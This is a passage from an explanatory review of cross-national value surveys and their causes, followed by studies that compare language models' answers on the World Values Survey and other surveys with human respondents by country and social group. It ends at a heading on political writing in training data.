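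A defender of Inglehart could reply that Hong Kong became rich later, so more of its adults grew up poor. Jackson and Medvedev similarly suggest that Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough to become less religious. They also suggest that wealth may give non-Western countries the confidence to reaffirm their own traditions. Comparing young adults who grew up equally secure in different regions would be a better test than comparing whole populations, because it would remove most of the delay between a country becoming rich and its adults' values changing.

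Neighbouring countries seem to have become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev mapped countries by their answers to all 40 questions and tested which characteristics predicted closeness in values. The effect of geographic distance rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last, and countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values. The researchers conclude that values have converged within regions while diverging globally.

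The evidence for regional convergence is weaker than the evidence for global divergence. The first figure rests on only 11 countries and the last on 52. Geography could also become a better predictor of values without any neighbours growing more alike. If the gap in values between Sweden and Norway stayed the same while both moved away from Asian values, the two would look closer compared with the rest of the world.

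### Disagreement within countries and populist voting

Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement grew within some countries and shrank within others, with no general trend. In *Cultural Divides and Populist Voting*, Brzezinski (2026) examined whether such changes affect elections, using data from 348 elections in 60 democracies between 1970 and 2019. He measured disagreement in two ways. Fractionalisation is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers, as in the German and Nigerian example above. Polarisation is higher when disagreements divide people into two opposing camps.

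Brzezinski measured populist voting by multiplying each party's vote share by a populism score from 0 to 10 and adding up the results. A party scored high if it set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and had little respect for opponents. He then compared each country with itself over time, accounting for unemployment, migration, economic growth and other conditions. The value surveys always came before the election, so the vote could not have changed the answers.

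When polarisation in a country rose one standard deviation above its usual level, its populism score rose by about 0.07 points. This is small on a ten-point scale, but it is about 14% of the normal variation within a country. The increase came from parties with traditional, authoritarian and nationalist positions, such as Fidesz in Hungary and the Alternative for Germany. Culturally liberal populist parties, such as Podemos in Spain, did not clearly gain. Without statistical adjustments, polarisation and populism were almost unrelated, because more polarised countries do not generally vote for more populist parties.

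The result depends heavily on which survey questions the measure includes. With all 395 questions, Brzezinski found no clear effect. When he removed 100 questions about behaviour, such as whether people vote or belong to a party, the estimated effect became more than five times as large and statistically significant. He argues that disagreement over values drives the result and that differences in behaviour obscure it. This is plausible, since two people can hold the same values while only one of them votes. But the result appears only with a particular choice of questions, so it needs confirmation with other data. A second measure of populism gave a similar but much less certain estimate.

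### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

All these comparisons assume measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose a person's answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × *v* + error,

where *v* is how strongly the person holds the value, *b* is how much the answer depends on it, and *a* is the answer someone would give if *v* were 0. Now take two countries where people are equally tolerant, with *v* = 5 and *b* = 1 in both. If *a* is 0 in one country and 1 in the other, the average answers will be 5 and 6, and the whole gap comes from the question. This could happen if "divorce" makes people think of a friendly separation in one country and an abandoned wife in the other.

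To compare how values relate to other things, such as education, researchers need *b* to be the same everywhere. To compare averages, they need *a* to be the same as well. Translation makes both harder to guarantee, even within one country such as Nigeria, where the interviews took place in English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Other people were also present at a quarter of the Nigerian interviews, which may have made some respondents more careful about what they said.

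The main dispute concerns the emancipative values index, which Welzel developed to measure how much people value freedom and equal opportunities. It combines 12 survey questions in four groups:

- independence and imagination, rather than obedience, as qualities for children
- equality between women and men in education, jobs and politics
- acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- free speech and a say in government, at work and in the community

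In *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), Boris Sokolov tested whether scores on the index can be compared across countries. He used a statistical model in which one underlying outlook accounts for the answers to all the questions. If the scores are comparable, the answers should be related to that outlook in much the same way in every country. He found that they were not, and concluded that researchers should not simply rank countries by their scores.

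Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), arguing that an index can fail such tests for purely arithmetical reasons. In Nigeria, for example, about 87% of respondents disagreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. When almost everyone gives similar answers, those answers cannot correlate strongly with anything else, even if everyone understands the question. The correlations then differ from those in a country where opinion is divided, so the index fails the test.

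Second, they argued that the index works in practice, because countries' average scores are related to other national characteristics as the theory predicts. Welzel has also argued that the index does not need to reflect a single underlying outlook. Health, education and income can be combined into a measure of human development even if they do not always go together, and the same could be true of the four groups of questions.

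The first argument convincingly shows that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently, but they may still have done so. The second is weaker, because if people in authoritarian countries hid their support for free speech out of fear, their scores would be too low, and the index would correlate with democracy more strongly than people's real values do.

Small differences between countries on the index are therefore hard to interpret, but a gap as large as the one between Japan and Nigeria on obedience is unlikely to come from wording alone. Changes within one country are safer to interpret than differences between countries. Pakistanis may always have understood "obedience" differently from Australians, but a constant difference in meaning cannot explain why the share of Pakistanis who chose it rose from 32% to 49%.

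## Separating the effect of culture from the effect of circumstances

Countries with different values usually also differ in income, institutions and history, so a correlation between a country's values and its politics doesn't show whether one causes the other. Europeans, for instance, tend to want more redistribution of income than Americans, and their governments redistribute more. Perhaps Europeans voted for welfare states because they already valued equality. They may also have come to value equality because they grew up with welfare states, or a history of strong trade unions may have produced both.

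Researchers can't assign people to cultures at random, but migration and changing borders sometimes approximate random assignment. Immigrants from many countries live under the same government, so researchers can compare people whose backgrounds differ but whose circumstances are similar. Germany is the opposite case, because one nation lived under two governments for 45 years.

### Immigrants living under the same government

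*Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2011) uses the European Social Survey to test whether immigrants' political views still reflect the country they were born in. Respondents said how far they agreed that the government should reduce income differences, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The sample was 6,249 adults, interviewed between 2002 and 2007, who had moved from one of 32 mostly European countries to another.

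The researchers estimated this equation:

*Sᵢ* = β₁*B* + β₂*Xᵢ* + θ*ᵣ* + ε*ᵢ*

- *Sᵢ* is immigrant *i*'s support for redistribution.
- *B* is the average support among natives of the immigrant's birth country.
- *Xᵢ* stands for personal characteristics such as age, education, income and religion, each with its own coefficient in β₂.
- θ*ᵣ* is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each country of residence *r*. It absorbs whatever the country's residents share, including its tax system, its level of inequality and its own culture.
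- ε*ᵢ* is the part of the answer that the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

Because of the fixed effects, the equation compares immigrants living in the same country, such as Portuguese and French people in Luxembourg. If people's views depended only on their present circumstances, β₁ would be 0, but the estimate was 0.34. Suppose average support is 4 in the country where Inês was born and 3 in the country where Karl was born. If both live in Luxembourg and are otherwise alike, the equation predicts that Inês will score 0.34 points higher than Karl.

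This effect is about as large as that of household income. A rise of one standard deviation in support in an immigrant's birth country went with a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in the immigrant's own support, while the same rise in household income (on a logarithmic scale) went with a fall of 0.07. That comparison somewhat understates the effect of income, because the equation also included education, source of income and employment, which partly measure the same thing. Without them, the two effects were almost equal in size, at 0.13 and −0.12. Birth country had about 60% as much effect as income and education combined.

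These effects don't help much in predicting one person's opinion. Adding the birth country's average support for redistribution and its income per person to the equation raised the share of variation it explained from 10.0% to only 10.6%. Immigrants from the same country disagree with one another about redistribution, just as the people who stayed there do.

### Could something other than culture explain the result?

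Immigrants choose to move, which could distort the estimate. If people who want redistribution move to countries that have a lot of it, immigrants in each country will resemble one another wherever they come from, and β₁ will be too low. It would be more worrying if emigrants from countries with high support for redistribution were mostly people who stand to gain from it, because β₁ would then partly measure self-interest.

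Luttmer and Singhal tested this by varying their control variables. The estimate was 0.26 when they controlled only for country of residence, and 0.29 when they controlled for 459 variables, including occupation, industry and parents' education. If self-interest explained the result, such detailed economic controls should have reduced the estimate sharply. The effect also remained when they excluded immigrants from former communist countries, and when they used only the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004. For selective migration to explain these results, the same kind of selection would have to occur on routes as different as Russia to Estonia and Britain to Ireland. Luttmer and Singhal acknowledge that selection could still involve traits the survey didn't measure.

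Immigrants' unfamiliarity with how their new country works probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The estimate was higher for people who had lived there for up to 20 years (0.48) than for those who had lived there longer (0.26), but the effect was still clear in the second group, and 20 years should be long enough to learn how a tax system works.

People from some countries might also be more likely to agree with survey statements, regardless of their views. To test this, the researchers scored each party by the average support for redistribution among the natives who voted for it. Each extra point of support in a voter's birth country was associated with voting for a party that scored 0.11 points higher, compared with an effect of 0.18 points on stated support among the same 2,328 voters. The votes were also self-reported, but a habit of agreeing with statements would not lead someone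 to name a particular party. The main weakness of this test is that it excludes most of the sample. Only 46% were eligible to vote and did so, and their birth country influenced them less than it influenced non-voters.

The children of immigrants provide another test, because they grew up in the country where they were interviewed. Among 4,632 people with at least one parent from another survey country, the effect of the parents' birth countries was 0.23, about two thirds of the effect among immigrants. It seemed stronger when both parents came from the same country, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

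Birth country mattered more where many people from the same country lived. The estimate was 0.68 for immigrants whose group made up a relatively large share of the population and 0.19 for the rest. Living among compatriots may help people keep their old views. People more attached to those views may also have chosen to live near compatriots.

This is good evidence that political views can outlast the circumstances in which they formed, but it doesn't show where the views came from. Luttmer and Singhal's definition of culture includes any lasting belief that people acquire from the society they grow up in, so a Romanian immigrant's support for redistribution would count whether it came from life under communism or from a much older tradition. The estimate of 0.34 describes the views of people who left a country. It doesn't mean that culture accounts for a third of the difference between national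 welfare states, because a country's policies also depend on its parties, its voting system and what it can afford.

### East and West Germans after reunification

In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) ask whether institutions can create such preferences. The border between East and West Germany depended on bargaining among the Allies and on where their armies stood in 1945, not on what Germans in either part wanted. Average incomes in the two parts had been almost identical before the war. By 1988, a West German with a university degree took home 70% more than a blue-collar worker, compared with 15% more in communist East Germany. In 1990 the East adopted the West's political and economic system almost overnight.

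This makes Germany a better test than a comparison of Eastern and Western Europe, whose cultures already differed before communism. Schwartz and colleagues had this problem with their three post-communist countries.

The data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents chose whether the state, private forces or a mixture of the two should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or supporting a family. The researchers compared people by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had moved since.

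East Germans were more in favour of state responsibility than West Germans with similar incomes, education and jobs, although forty-five years of an intrusive state might have turned them against it. In 1997 the difference was 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on the type of security. It was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. East Germans were also more likely to believe that a person's success depends on social conditions, which explains part of the difference. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that another part came from being used to a state that provided everything. The comparison can't separate the effects of communist schooling, state television and everyday experience, because East Germans had all three at once.

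Migration also complicates the comparison. About 3 million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19 million. If people who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured the state more even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that individual East Germans should then have kept their views after 1990, whereas many moved towards the West German position.

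They estimated that the two sides would converge completely in one to two generations. The 2006 version gives 20 to 40 years, assuming convergence continued at a steady pace. About a third of the change would come from younger people replacing older ones, and the rest from people changing their minds. Inglehart's theory would suggest a smaller role for changes of mind.

East and West did not keep converging at that steady pace. When the panel included the question again in 2017, unemployment was the only issue on which they had clearly moved closer since 2002. The gap on security during illness was 9.8 points, only 1.5 points smaller than 15 years earlier. At that rate it would take almost another century to close. Most of the convergence after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, as Inglehart would have expected.

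These later figures also weaken the reply about migration, because individuals' views would also have stayed different if selective migration had caused the gap. The age pattern doesn't settle the matter either, since the oldest East Germans were also the ones who could have left before 1961. Economists have since found that the two regions already differed in some respects before the division. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to explain why so many East Germans changed their minds between 1997 and 2002 unless the system people live under affects what they want from it.

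The preferences also outlasted the regime that encouraged them and became part of a culture that parents pass on. People born in the 1990s to East German parents were more likely to favour the state than those born to West German parents, wherever they now lived. They had never lived under communism, so they probably learned this preference at home, as the children of immigrants seem to have done.

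### Do culture zones explain democracy?

In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) makes the much broader claim that the culture zone a country belongs to explains some 70% of the variation in how democratic countries are. He finds this in every year since 1960, although the number of democracies has risen and fallen. The article's online appendix gives a range of 60% to 75% and describes the division as between Western and non-Western zones.

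"Explains" has a narrow statistical meaning here. Take four invented countries with democracy scores from 0 to 1:

| Country | Zone | Democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western | 0.9 |
| B | Western | 0.7 |
| C | Non-Western | 0.5 |
| D | Non-Western | 0.1 |

The average score is 0.55, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.35. If we measure each country's distance from the average of its own zone, the squares add up to 0.10. The zones therefore explain 1 − 0.10/0.35, or about 71% of the variation. But if A and B were also the two richest countries, or the two with American military bases, wealth or military bases would explain the same 71%. Real Western countries have much in common besides their values, including early industrialisation and, for many, decades of military alliance.

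Welzel argues that the zones differ most decisively in how widely people hold emancipative values, which he measures with the 12-question index of support for freedom and equal opportunities. Like Inglehart, he expects these values to spread from one generation to the next as education and living standards rise. A regime can then become too authoritarian for its population, and as this mismatch grows, a transition to democracy becomes more likely. He names Argentina, Chile, Czechoslovakia and South Africa among the countries that were much less democratic around 1980 than expected from their people's values. All four later became democracies. In the 1990s, Hungary and Poland instead adopted institutions that were more democratic than expected from their people's values, and populist leaders later weakened those institutions.

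He concedes that the correlation between values and democracy doesn't show what causes it, so in the appendix he compares how both changed over about a generation. Regimes tended to move towards their population's values, but values did not move towards the regime. He concludes that culture influences regimes more than the reverse.

This test depends on knowing what people valued before the surveys began in 1981. Welzel estimates it from later interviews, on the assumption that people's values are largely settled by about 25. The answers of people born in 1935, for example, stand for their country's values in 1970, when they were 35. He then subtracts a little to allow for older people having become more liberal over time. The formula is

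estimate = *E* − 0.002 × (age − 35) × *E*/0.60,

where *E* is the person's score today, from 0 to 1. A 75-year-old who scored 0.60 in 2010 would count as 0.52 for 1970, and one who scored 0.30 would count as 0.26.

For the 446 cases where a real survey exists for the same country and year, the estimates closely match the survey results, with a correlation of 0.95. This supports the estimates for the period since 1981 but is little evidence that those for 1970 are accurate. If a country's first survey came after its transition to democracy, and democracy had made older people more liberal, the method would place some of that change before the transition. It would then look as if the country had democratic values under a dictatorship and those values caused the transition. This is a real concern because many East Germans changed their views as adults after their regime fell.

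### The case for reverse causation

Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by demand?*, argue that democracy produces these values. They studied self-expression values, which overlap heavily with emancipative values but also include trust in other people. Like Welzel, they found that countries with more of these values are more democratic. But countries where the values spread between the early 1990s and the early 2000s did not tend to become more democratic over the same period. If anything, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.25). South Africa, Taiwan and Slovakia moved towards democracy without much change in values. Values changed in Jordan and Russia, but neither became a democracy.

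A decade may be too short for this comparison, since Welzel expects a mismatch to build up for a generation before a regime gives way. Dahlum and Knutsen therefore also used statistical models that allow for slow change, lasting differences between countries and the influence of democracy on values. They found no sign that self-expression values make a transition to democracy more likely or help existing democracies survive, but they found some evidence that experience of democracy strengthens these values.

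One of their examples is West Germany, where the Allies imposed democracy after 1945. Few people at the time would have described German political culture as liberal. In 1959–60, only 19% of West Germans thought that most people could be trusted, compared with 49% in the UK. By 2013, 45% of Germans thought so. Living in a democracy may have taught Germans to trust one another, although they also became much richer during those years.

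A country can also become democratic for reasons that have little to do with what most people value. In Portugal, the transition began with a military coup. In Spain and Chile, negotiations between rival elites were important. And when a population wants more freedom, its government can resist by buying off opponents or locking them up. According to Dahlum and Knutsen, Iran scores fairly high on self-expression values, but its government has cut off phone and internet access during unrest.

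Welzel explains some of these cases by pointing out that the Soviet Union and the United States kept unpopular dictatorships in power during the Cold War, so mismatches could last for decades. This is a reasonable explanation for East Germany, but it implies that foreign armies can matter more than culture for as long as they stay. The 70% figure is best read as describing where democracies are found, not how much democracy would spread if values changed. The evidence that values influence regimes at all is also weaker than the evidence that regimes influence values.

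Regimes can also affect how people understand survey questions. Welzel reports that more than half of World Values Survey respondents regard obedience to rulers as part of what democracy means. Authoritarian governments teach this idea through schools and the media (their influence on published text also affects what language models learn). Two people who say they support democracy may therefore want opposite things. Welzel avoids part of this problem by measuring emancipative values instead of support for democracy. Under every type of regime, people with stronger emancipative values were less likely to confuse democracy with obedience.

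However, people in autocracies may still hide their support for free speech out of fear, which would inflate the correlation between values and democracy. Studying emigrants could help, because someone who has moved from an autocracy to a democracy has less reason to fear an interviewer. Luttmer and Singhal's results can't settle this, because most of the immigrants they studied came from democracies, and the survey question was about income differences, a much safer subject than whether people should obey their rulers.

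## Giving human value surveys to language models

People in dozens of countries have answered the World Values Survey, so researchers can put the same questions to a language model and measure whose answers are closest to the model's. Since 2023, most of these studies have found that models answer more like people in the United States and north-western Europe than like people elsewhere, and this is usually true of Chinese models too. The method can detect this broad lean, but it shows less about how a model ranks political goals, because few of the questions require a choice between goals.

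### From a question to a set of shares

Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose multiple-choice questions that people in many countries have answered.
2. Put each question to the model with the same answer options, many times or in several wordings.
3. Turn the replies into shares. If the model picks "keep order" in 20 runs out of 100, that option gets 20%.
4. Measure the distance between the model's shares and those of each country's respondents.
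5. Average the distances over all the questions and rank the countries.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explains that the World Values Survey suits this purpose because its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and its questionnaire exists in more than 50 languages.

Some researchers carry out the third step by counting replies. Others, if they can see the probability a model calculates for each option before it writes anything, use those probabilities as the shares. Others ask the model what percentage of a population would choose each option. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses these stated percentages because a model's replies can vary for reasons unrelated to how people's opinions vary.

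Counting a model's replies shows how the model itself tends to answer, while asking it to state percentages shows what it predicts about other people. The two methods can give different results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when answering one reply at a time.

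Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests given to models, that a model's training data may have included the test questions. If the data also included the published survey results, the model could reproduce a country's percentages from memory.

### Three measures of distance

Suppose researchers put Inglehart's four-goal question to a model and compare its first choices with those of an invented country:

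| First choice | Country | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep order | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| More say for people | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Fight rising prices | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Protect free speech | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The simplest measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the gaps between the shares. It runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). For the invented model it is (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.50, so half of the model's answers would have to change to match the country's. For comparison, Germany and Nigeria were about 0.3 apart on this question in 2017–18.

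Jensen–Shannon distance compares both sets of shares with their midpoint:

distance = √[½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)]

Here *pᵢ* is the country's share for option *i*, *qᵢ* is the model's share, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two. The four goals contribute 0.048, 0.036, 0.052 and 0.071 to the sum under the square root. The total is about 0.207, so the distance is about 0.46. Many studies instead report similarity, which is one minus the distance, or about 0.54 in this example.

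Both gaps are 25 points, but free speech contributes twice as much as "more say" because the measure gives more weight to a gap when the shares are small, and a rise from 5% to 30% is a sixfold increase. The result also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the same answers would give a distance of 0.38 and a similarity of 0.62, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

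Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance both ignore the order of the answer options. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly" on a four-point scale, both measures put a model that always answers "agree" and a model that always answers "disagree strongly" at the maximum distance of 1, although "agree" is closer to the country's answer.

Wasserstein distance respects the order. It measures how much of the total has to move, and how many steps along the scale. Divided by its maximum, it is

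distance = Σ |*Pₖ* − *Qₖ*| / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of options, *Pₖ* and *Qₖ* are the shares of the country and the model that fall in the first *k* options, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. The model that answers "agree" is now at 1/3 and the other at 1. This makes Wasserstein distance the better choice for ratings and scales of agreement. It makes no sense for the four goals, because free speech is not a step further along a scale than stable prices.

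### Placing a model on the two axes

Other researchers place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel axes using its answers to the ten survey items that determine countries' positions. Answers to the four-goal question are converted to the usual index from 1 (materialist) to 3 (postmaterialist). If a model predicts that 10% of people would choose the materialist pair, 40% a mixed pair and 50% the postmaterialist pair, its index is 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 = 2.4.

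The researchers then express each answer relative to human respondents. If people averaged 1.8 on the index with a standard deviation of 0.6, the model's 2.4 would become +1. Daryani and colleagues average the standardised items on each axis. Tao and colleagues weight each item by how strongly it correlates with the axis among human respondents, then rescale the results to the units of the published map. The distance between a model and a country is the length of the straight line between their points. The two studies use different units, so a distance of 0.5 in one does not equal 0.5 in the other.

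A map is easier to read than hundreds of separate distances, but it loses a lot of information. The two axes capture most of the differences between countries on the ten items but, according to Tao and colleagues, only 39% of the variation among individual respondents. Averages also hide disagreement. If half of a country rates abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 would seem close to that country, even though nobody there gave that answer.

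### Early results, 2023 and 2024

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used opinion poll questions to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. They recorded the probabilities that one of Anthropic's models gave to the answer options. They then scored the model's similarity to each country as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between those probabilities and the distribution of the country's survey answers, averaged over the questions.

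The model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This may be because most of its pretraining text was in English, or because most of the people who had rated its answers were North Americans. Durmus and colleagues also compared versions with different amounts of training on human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

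One question directly tested political priorities by having respondents choose whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was closer to Americans than to Russians, but far from both. Ranking countries by their similarity to the model can't show this, because some country has to come first even if the model resembles none of them.

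In the best-known study to use the map, Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model to answer as "an average human being", and for all but the oldest they repeated the questions with ten variants of that phrase, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". They set the models to always give their most likely answer, so that differences would come from the wording rather than chance.

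All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression but varied more between secular and traditional values, with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o more secular and GPT-4-turbo more traditional. The average distance to 107 countries and territories did not fall steadily with newer models. It was 2.39 for GPT-3, 3.35 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 2.42 for GPT-4o.

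### Newer models and Chinese models

These early studies covered only American models, so they could not separate the developer's country from other causes. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map method with 12 models from several regions. Two of the models refused to answer some of the ten questions, so the researchers could not place them. The other ten, including all four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half of the map. These are six of them:

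| Model | Developer's country | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular-rational (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

The two Qwen models come from the same company and generation but are more than 4.5 units apart on the second axis, so the developer's culture cannot explain the gap. As in the earlier study, the models are close together on self-expression but spread out on religion and tradition. The exact positions are not very reliable, since changing the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units, and most of the 12 models were small or already old in 2026.

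Daryani and colleagues tested a larger and more recent model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries in the study. The average country is only 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that gave average answers would have come closer. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, which shows that the models contained far more information about each country's values than their answers to the general prompt suggested.

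*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a model's country of origin affects its answers. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, casual sex and euthanasia are ever justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers compared its average ratings with those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if a model and a person rated the items in exactly the same pattern and around 0 if the patterns were unrelated.

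On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. For the survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Prompting in Chinese or giving the model a Chinese identity narrowed it only slightly. Much of the gap came from a few questions. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and beating children and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to as less justifiable.

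This is strong evidence about sexual and family morality, where countries differ most, but weak evidence about politics. Haslett and colleagues did not use the survey's questions on security and political regimes, some of which have no answers from China, so their results do not show whether a Chinese model puts public order before free speech.

In most other comparisons, too, models do not match respondents from their home country especially well. Czolgowski and Iyasele had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model simulate respondents from all three countries, and scored them by normalised Wasserstein distance. None of the models did best on its own country. The largest distance of the nine model-country combinations, 0.436, was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents.

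*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) provides the main contrary evidence. It used debate statements instead of survey questions to score models on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as how readily people accept unequal power. When the researchers tested models in their home languages, Qwen came close to Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek resembled the United States in its low acceptance of unequal power. A Chinese origin may therefore matter more in some models, or for some topics and languages, than the results from the justifiability questions suggest.

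*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found the same main pattern of unevenness between countries in the International Social Survey Programme as in the World Values Survey, although the two surveys cover different topics.

### Schwartz's values in three models

The map provides little information about values such as power, achievement and benevolence. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) therefore had DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0 rate how well they matched the 40 descriptions of people that Schwartz and colleagues had used in 15 countries.

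As Segerer expected, the models rated some values above others. All three favoured self-transcendence, the group that contains benevolence and universalism. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for these items as for those on openness to change. He also expected DeepSeek, as a Chinese model, to rate self-transcendence higher than the other two did and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lower, but only the second expectation held. DeepSeek's odds of a higher rating for power and achievement were about an eighth of what the pattern in the other models would predict, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to nine tenths.

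Segerer reads this as a sign of collectivist culture, but a simpler explanation may be that DeepSeek and Gemini differ mainly in how they describe being a chatbot. Explaining its rating for a person who wants to impress others, DeepSeek wrote, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions". Gemini also denied having a personal wish to impress, but reasoned that users and developers judge its performance, and settled on "a little like me". The high ratings for benevolence have a similar explanation, since developers train assistants to be helpful.

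The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that DeepSeek is closer to Chinese people than Gemini is. It also rests on the assumption that DeepSeek learned mostly from Chinese text, but Haslett and colleagues note that the company has not disclosed its training data. In a larger study, *GYROval* (2026), Zhang and Han gave a 57-item Schwartz survey to 30 models from ten developers and collected more than 50,000 answers.

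### Is country or social position the better predictor?

Comparing a model with national averages leaves out most of the variation in human values, which lies within countries. A model that seems close to Sweden might instead be close to educated, secular people, of whom Sweden has many. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested this by comparing models with individuals, using 2023–24 European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

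Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral answered 47 questions on values and opinions, 20 times each and only in English. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer and left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. For each person and question, they calculated

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

and averaged the results. If a respondent answers 2 on a five-point question and the model answers 4, the alignment is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Like Wasserstein distance, this formula respects the order of the options.

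The alignment score also favours answers near the middle. On an 11-option scale from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is at most five steps from anyone's, so its alignment can't fall below 0.55. An answer of 10 could score as little as 0.09. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the midpoint, and they had the two highest averages, 0.745 and 0.708. The averages are therefore a poor guide to which model represents Europeans best. Differences between groups of people are more informative, and the researchers found that a tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main differences.

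Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09, larger than the gap for any single social trait. Protestants were 0.05 closer than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and the gap between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their income was 0.04. Women were only 0.01 closer than men. People with more education, higher incomes and professional jobs were closer than average, so the models lean towards better-off people within rich Western countries as well as towards those countries.

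Differences in social make-up explain little of why some countries are closer to a model than others. When the researchers reweighted the national samples to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits, the spread between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.032 to 0.029. A Swede and a Bulgarian with similar jobs, schooling and religion would still tend to differ in how close their answers are to the model's.

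Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's alignment. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 social traits together, or more. Country and traits combined explained between 28% and 43%, so each adds information that the other lacks.

The answer changed when the researchers used only the survey's 21 questions on Schwartz's values. Country explained much less than social traits did for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and remained far ahead only for Claude Opus 4.6. The full set of questions also covers subjects such as gay rights, climate change and European unification, where national politics and media may strongly influence people's views. A model may therefore match someone's basic values but not their views on what the government should do.

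## How a society's political writing enters training data

Language models learn most of what they know about politics from web pages, which are not a fair sample of what people think. Some governments publish large amounts of free political text, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the programs that collect pages. Researchers have found wording from Chinese state media in common training data and shown that training a model on such text makes its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. When a country's press is less free, commercial models also tend to describe its government more favourably in that country's language. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from state media and how much from the views of people who write in that language.

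### From web page to training data

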